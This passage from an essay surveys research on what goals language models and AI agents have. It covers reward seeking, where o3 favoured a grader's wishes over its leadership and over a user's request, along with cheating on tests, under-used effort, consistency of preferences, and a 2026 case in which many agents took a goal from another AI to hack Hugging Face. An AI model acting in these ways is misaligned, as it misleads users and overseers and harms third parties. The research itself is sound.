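Setting the leadership against the grader matters because a model that learned only that the grader likes something might assume that everyone likes it, and comply to be helpful. Here the model from late in training mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, even though it had read that the leadership wanted the opposite. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. There was a similar trend with harmless coding-style choices, though it was weak on some tasks.

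This is the best evidence so far that reward-based training can make a language model pursue its grader's approval, and it counts against applying Turner's conclusion to language models without further argument. But it does not quite show what he denied. A "reward optimiser" in his sense would reliably give up the task for the reward, and in this test finishing the task was also the way to get the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary, includes a hand-picked example that comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

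Højmark and colleagues explain that a model may also cheat without seeking a grader's approval, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit. Conversely, a model that wants approval may behave perfectly when it expects honest work to score best. Cheating and approval-seeking often occur together, though. In one test of coding style, training a model to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points, while another model's gap rose only from 2 to 15.

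The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the fake documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. The results also don't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first explanation more likely for current models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes of o3 that "we can't tell what it is".

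### A loss for predicting text

None of this applies directly to the first stage of a language model's training, in which a loss scores its predictions of existing text. Suppose that 60 percent of beginners make the same blunder in a chess position, and the model has to predict a beginner's next move. If it gives the blunder a probability of 0.6, its average loss is −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.67. If it gives the blunder a probability of only 0.1, which might be reasonable for a strong player, its average loss is 1.42. Training therefore pushes the model toward predicting the blunder, even though the blunder loses the game.

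The fact that training lowers the model's loss doesn't mean that the model's goal is a low loss. A system with that goal might steer a conversation with a user toward repetitive text that is easy to predict. Training never rewards such steering, because the model can't affect the text it has to predict.

A model trained only on this loss can still act as if it had goals. If it continues a letter from a customer demanding a refund, it will produce arguments for a refund. That goal is the imagined customer's, and a different opening would produce a writer with different aims. Training on a loss can also give a model one consistent goal if all the data reflect that goal. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned only to match Stockfish's estimates, but it plays to win because those estimates measure the chance of winning.

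### What later training and instructions add

Developers then train the model further. In one common method, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they collect people's preferences between answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a neural network, and its predictions can be wrong. A language model trained this way might have the goal of helping people, pleasing the people who judged the answers, or getting a high score.

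| Stage | What developers score or supply | Candidate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Probability given to the next word | None of its own, or those of the writer it imitates |
| Human preferences | A reward model's score | Helping the user, pleasing judges, a high score |
| Maths and coding tasks | Correct answers, passed tests | Solving the problem, passing the tests, satisfying the grader |
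| Written instructions | A task and rules for doing it | What the developer or user asked for, read strictly or loosely |

Later stages of training work on what is already in the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a study in which even random rewards significantly improved a model's mathematical reasoning. The reported explanation is that training brought out useful ways of reasoning the model already had. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned its aim from what the reward favoured.

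The documents a model is trained on can also affect which of the candidate goals it adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a written specification of how the models should behave, before the usual training on good behaviour. Models with different specifications adopted different values even when their later training was identical, so their values could not have been predicted from the final training objective alone.

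Instructions come after training and don't change the model's parameters. A user can ask a model to book a flight, and it may pursue that goal for an hour, although no reward function specified that flight. Training has at most taught it to follow requests. In such cases the training objective describes the immediate goal poorly, and that goal may not last until the task is finished.

### Bonuses and fitness

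A firm's bonus scheme resembles a reward function. Suppose a courier company wants parcels to reach customers and pays drivers $2 for each one they mark as delivered. A driver who delivers 90 parcels honestly earns $180. Another delivers 70, hides 40 in a hedge, marks all 110 as delivered and earns $220. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in for the real goal "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the real goal. This bonus fails that test because the second driver earns more while delivering fewer parcels. The company has also rewarded a means as if it were an end, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) identifies as a common fault of reward functions.

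The comparison explains how an objective can differ from what its designer wanted, but it is misleading about what happens inside the system. The driver wanted money before she took the job, and she understands the scheme, so she can change her behaviour as soon as the company changes it. A network needs no prior wish for reward, because training alters its parameters directly. If the porch-light robot's developers changed the reward without retraining it, the robot would behave as before. The late version of o3 was more like the driver, since its behaviour followed its beliefs about what the grader would reward.

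Evolutionary fitness is a better comparison for the porch-light robot. Natural selection favoured predators that left more surviving offspring, but a wolf hunts because it is hungry, without considering how many descendants a meal will bring. Likewise, the gyrfalcons that chased robotic birds were responding to something that had accompanied food in their ancestors' lives. Hubinger and colleagues mention people who decide not to have children. These cases show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a creature that pursues it, and Turner needs only that to answer the argument from selection.

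These examples don't show how often training will go wrong in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison evocative but don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. Natural selection works on genes over generations, while a training algorithm adjusts a network's parameters directly, often many thousands of times. Animals also learn many of their aims during their lives. Developers can choose what a system encounters in training, so a team that notices the porch-light problem can switch off some of the lights and train the robot again.

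*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The same early training teaches them about rewards and graders, so a language model can aim at its score, unlike a wolf, which has no concept of fitness and so could never aim at it.

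## Which part of a language-model system is the agent, and are its goals stable?

A language model can demand a refund on behalf of a customer in one conversation and refuse one on behalf of a shop in the next, with no change to its parameters. It isn't clear whether those goals belong to the parameters, the character the model presents, one running conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, or a team of such systems.

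By late 2026, language-model agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they work in large teams. One common measure is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes about half the time. Levine reports that this length rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026 on a set of software tasks.

### One bug, five candidates

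Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A developer types "find out why and fix it" and goes to lunch.

1. The software around the model adds the request to a set of standing instructions and sends the text to the model.
2. The model writes a command that searches the shop's code. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the conversation.
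3. The model reads the result and writes that the shop sends a payment again whenever the bank is slow to answer. It saves this in a file of notes.
4. It asks a second copy of the model, which has its own conversation, to write a test that imitates a slow bank.
5. The test produces a double charge, as predicted. The first copy changes the code, and the test passes.

| Candidate | Perception | World model | Planning | Goal |
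|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | None until a computer runs them | General knowledge of code and payments | None until a computer runs them | Tendencies from training, such as following requests |
| Character | Whatever the conversation tells it | What it appears to believe about the shop | The plan it states | To be a good assistant and fix the bug |
| One conversation | The request and the search results | General knowledge, plus what it has found out about this shop | Written reasoning and the computation behind it | The developer's request |
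| Model with tools and memory | The same, plus files and notes it can open | The same, plus saved notes | The same, plus trying changes out | The request and the standing instructions |
| Team | Everything its members read | Spread over several conversations | One copy divides the work, and each plans its part | The request, as members pass it on |

### The parameters and the parts they play

The best argument for treating the parameters as the agent is that they carry over from one job to the next. If a coding agent cuts corners for every customer, the cause is probably in the parameters, and retraining is the obvious remedy. But a file of parameters on a disk does nothing by itself, and the same file can serve both the customer and the shop in a sale.

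Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own. If its input opens by describing a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write. They therefore call the running model a simulator and the assistant a character it plays. The goals belong to the character, much as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. They also reject the idea that a hidden agent behind the characters picks roles to serve its own goals.

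They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A model may instead give answers that fit its earlier ones without picking an object. If the guesser gives up and regenerates the model's final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with the answers so far.

The coding agent could be in the same position if it wrote "I think I know what's wrong" before naming a cause. But once the notes mention the slow bank, later steps build on that. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write down its chosen object in a hidden monologue, and models that reason in writing before they answer can do this routinely.

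Their account is strongest for models that have completed only the first stage of training. They acknowledge that the line between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning, which current coding agents have had a lot of. They also warn against taking comfort from the word "role-play", because a character with access to a bank account can send real money to a swindler.

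*What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that the characters really have beliefs, desires and intentions, but takes no position on whether they are conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees and calls the lasting companion in a chat an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the transcript to connect them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, even if each one has detailed notes from the last.

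Keeling and Street reply that two doctors differ in many ways, whereas two copies of a model respond to the same transcript with the same dispositions. A second doctor with all the first one's memories and habits of thought would presumably continue the first one's mind. They concede that this reply doesn't cover services that send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Their main argument is that the character was never inside a model. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons keep up a queen and a bard together, and each has to track what both characters want. In the same way, the user and the model create the assistant together, each predicting the other. Keeling and Street borrow Dennett's test for real patterns, arguing that what the assistant seems to want lets anyone predict a good deal of the conversation, which nobody could predict from brain cells and computer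 chips.

This fits a long chat better than the double charge, where the developer wrote one sentence and took no further part. Two copies of a model that hand work to each other could perhaps sustain characters between them, as two players do, but then the user would not be essential.

### The conversation, the tools and the team

The philosopher David Chalmers ties the agent to a single conversation. His abstract in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* says that we talk to virtual entities bound to that conversation's memory. As quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he calls a series of running copies of a model a "thread". Each copy becomes the successor of the previous one when the service passes it the conversation so far. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online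 shopping cart, which many machines around the world implement, and describes such virtual things as no less real than everyday ones.

Chalmers calls the thread a quasi-agent. It has a quasi-belief if an observer can sensibly interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a mind. He admits that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can meet this standard. The abstract of a May 2026 talk, in Bay Area Science's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), uses the phrase "at least quasi-agents", which leaves open the possibility that they are more than quasi-agents.

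Congdon objects that a thread has less unity than Chalmers suggests. A service could alternate between two different models word by word, and Congdon expects that the text would still make sense. A user can also tell the assistant to play a villain, and its apparent beliefs reverse at once. The first point barely weakens Chalmers's view, because a thread needs only a shared history and not a single model. The second shows that threads and characters differ, since one thread can contain an assistant and then a villain. If the developer returned and typed "forget the bug and update the price list", the thread would continue with a new goal, as an employee would.

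This view is harder to apply to long jobs. Suppose the conversation grows too long for the model to read, and the software starts a new one with only the notes. The thread has arguably ended, but work on the double charge continues.

Counting the notes as part of the agent solves this. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) listed 67 agentic systems available in 2024 and excluded language models on their own. It describes today's agents as compounds of a model and "scaffolding", the added software for planning, memory and tools. A product that could run on either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o got one entry, so by this count an agent remains the same agent when its parameters are replaced. The compound of model and scaffolding is also the candidate that most clearly perceives and acts, because the model can't open a file without the software around it. It is less clear where this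 agent ends, since the notes and the shop's code are both files that the model reads and edits. Only the notes seem to belong to the agent, presumably because they guide the work, while the code is what is being worked on.

Miehling and colleagues argue for looking at the largest unit. They think developers underestimate the abilities and risks of AI agents by studying models one at a time, because interacting agents can do together what none can do alone. In the example, one copy formed a hypothesis and the other built the experiment that tested it. By Jørgensen and colleagues' standard, the pair is itself an agent if a simpler model with a single decision-maker still predicts what the pair does when circumstances change. That simpler model would fail if the developer cancelled the job and only the first copy stopped.

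More than one candidate can qualify as the agent, as we would expect if judgements of agency depend on a frame of reference. The running system, with its files and tools, is the most useful thing to look at when predicting whether a particular bug will get fixed, while the parameters matter more when predicting how the same product will treat the next customer. Most research on whether goals are stable compares a model's behaviour across many separate runs, so it addresses the second kind of prediction.

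### How hard models try

An agent can fail because it isn't able to do the job or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second problem separately. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 percent. For a 9-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.9 centimetres, and averaging four readings halves it.

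The researchers tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's average 17 and the model's average 16, the model scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1, because its towers only need to be as tall as those of a simulated builder with the same measurement errors.

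Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. The length of the text the models had to read didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

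The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model. A low score is harder to interpret, because developers also train models to be brief and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say their score covers only the goal in the prompt. They tested models from early 2025 in a single toy environment, and excluded models trained to reason at length because those kept inventing the environment's replies.

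### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the economists' test of consistency to 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average, so a model may choose differently on different occasions. If one outcome's average is 1 higher than another's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the higher one about 84 percent of the time.

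The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 percent of sets of three options, compared with a quarter for a system that chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

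Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The models' preferences are consistent in a way that random choice or simple imitation of scattered opinions wouldn't easily produce. But these are mostly stated preferences, which have no consequences for the model. Answers to the open-ended questions are closer to decisions, but they are still only text.

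The study also gives a reason to doubt that the preferences belong to the parameters. To compare models with politicians, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians would, so the same parameters produced many different rankings. The ranking that Mazeika and colleagues attribute to a model may belong to the character it presents by default. Developers still have good reason to study that character, since it is the one most users interact with.

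Further training can change the ranking too. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations that weren't in the training data. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. That is a preference for stable goals, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models resist retraining.

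### Errors on long tasks

When an AI system does something wrong, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be inconsistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into these two parts by giving models the same task at least 30 times. Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ. The total error is bias² + variance, and "error-incoherence" is the share that comes from variance.

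Suppose two coding agents each face two software tests. Agent A always passes the first and fails the second. Agent B passes each test half the time, at random. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, both have an average squared error of 0.5.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because when the researchers split the runs on each task into a longer and a shorter half, variance made up a considerably larger share of the errors in the longer half, though the two halves had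 similar scores.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate each step of a program that moves toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

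An agent's error can have a higher share of variance without its behaviour being more erratic. On a single pass-or-fail test where the chance of passing is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the share equals p. An agent that passes 90 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that passes 10 percent of the time has 0.1. A better agent can look more incoherent because a smaller share of its error is systematic. This matters when comparing strong and weak models, but much less when comparing long and short runs with similar scores.

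Combining several attempts reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. If bias² were 0.04 and variance 0.16, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. A coding agent can do something similar by running tests and undoing bad changes, but an agent can't undo an email it has already sent to a customer.

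Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this only for tasks whose scoring matches what people want. They acknowledge that if the training objective is wrong, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. The late version of o3 showed this kind of error, usually doing what it believed its grader rewarded.

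Varied results can also come from a system with a stable goal, just as a chess player who always tries to win can lose in many different ways. It is difficult to tell from outside whether the goal or only the results vary. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that mismatches between a system's world model and its environment strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals.

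### Steady preferences and erratic work

Mazeika and colleagues found more consistency in larger models, and Hägele and colleagues found more inconsistency in longer runs. Both can be right, because a small mistake has more opportunity to grow in a long task than in a one-letter answer that chooses between two outcomes. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

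The coding agent could show all three patterns. It may prefer a thorough repair to a quick one whenever someone asks. But it may run the slow-bank test once instead of the twenty times needed, just as the block-builders took too few measurements. If the developer restarted the whole job ten times, the agent's failures might break the shop in different ways.

Current systems succeed at day-long tasks, which shows that errors needn't accumulate until the task fails. An agent can make many errors and still finish if it notices and repairs them. Hägele and colleagues' figures come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to how often today's systems fail, but the distinction between steady and scattered errors still applies to today's systems.

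### A goal from another AI agent

Even a system with stable preferences can take on a new goal within a single message. The hundreds of AI agents that set out to hack Hugging Face in July 2026 got that goal from another AI agent and, according to Levine, not from any human. Investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the hack.

This case is hard to fit with a definition in which a reward or loss function sets the goal. Training had at most taught the agents to follow requests, and the message supplied the goal, as a user's request to book a flight does. A defender of the working definition could reply that training had given the agents the more general goal of following their instructions, and that hacking the site was a means to it. That may be true, but the same general goal would also cover fixing a double charge, so someone who knew only the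 training objective couldn't have predicted the attack.

Levine thinks that calculators and compilers have no goals and that any goal belongs to their operator, but that this isn't true of AI agents. In this case, no human operator had supplied the goal. The definition that Miehling and colleagues use fits the case more easily because it doesn't require a system to have chosen its own objective. Under that definition, a system that takes its goal from a colleague, a customer or another program can still be an agent.

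Whether the goal came from outside also depends on which candidate we call the agent. If each of the hundreds of conversations is an agent, the goal came from outside, in a message, but if the whole group is one agent, including the member that supplied the goal, it came from within. The working definition would be better if it required a system to have a goal but left open where the goal came from. The source still matters for stopping such an attack. Retraining the model could make its copies less likely to accept goals like this one, but an engineer who has to act within the hour would need to find the agent sending the messages.
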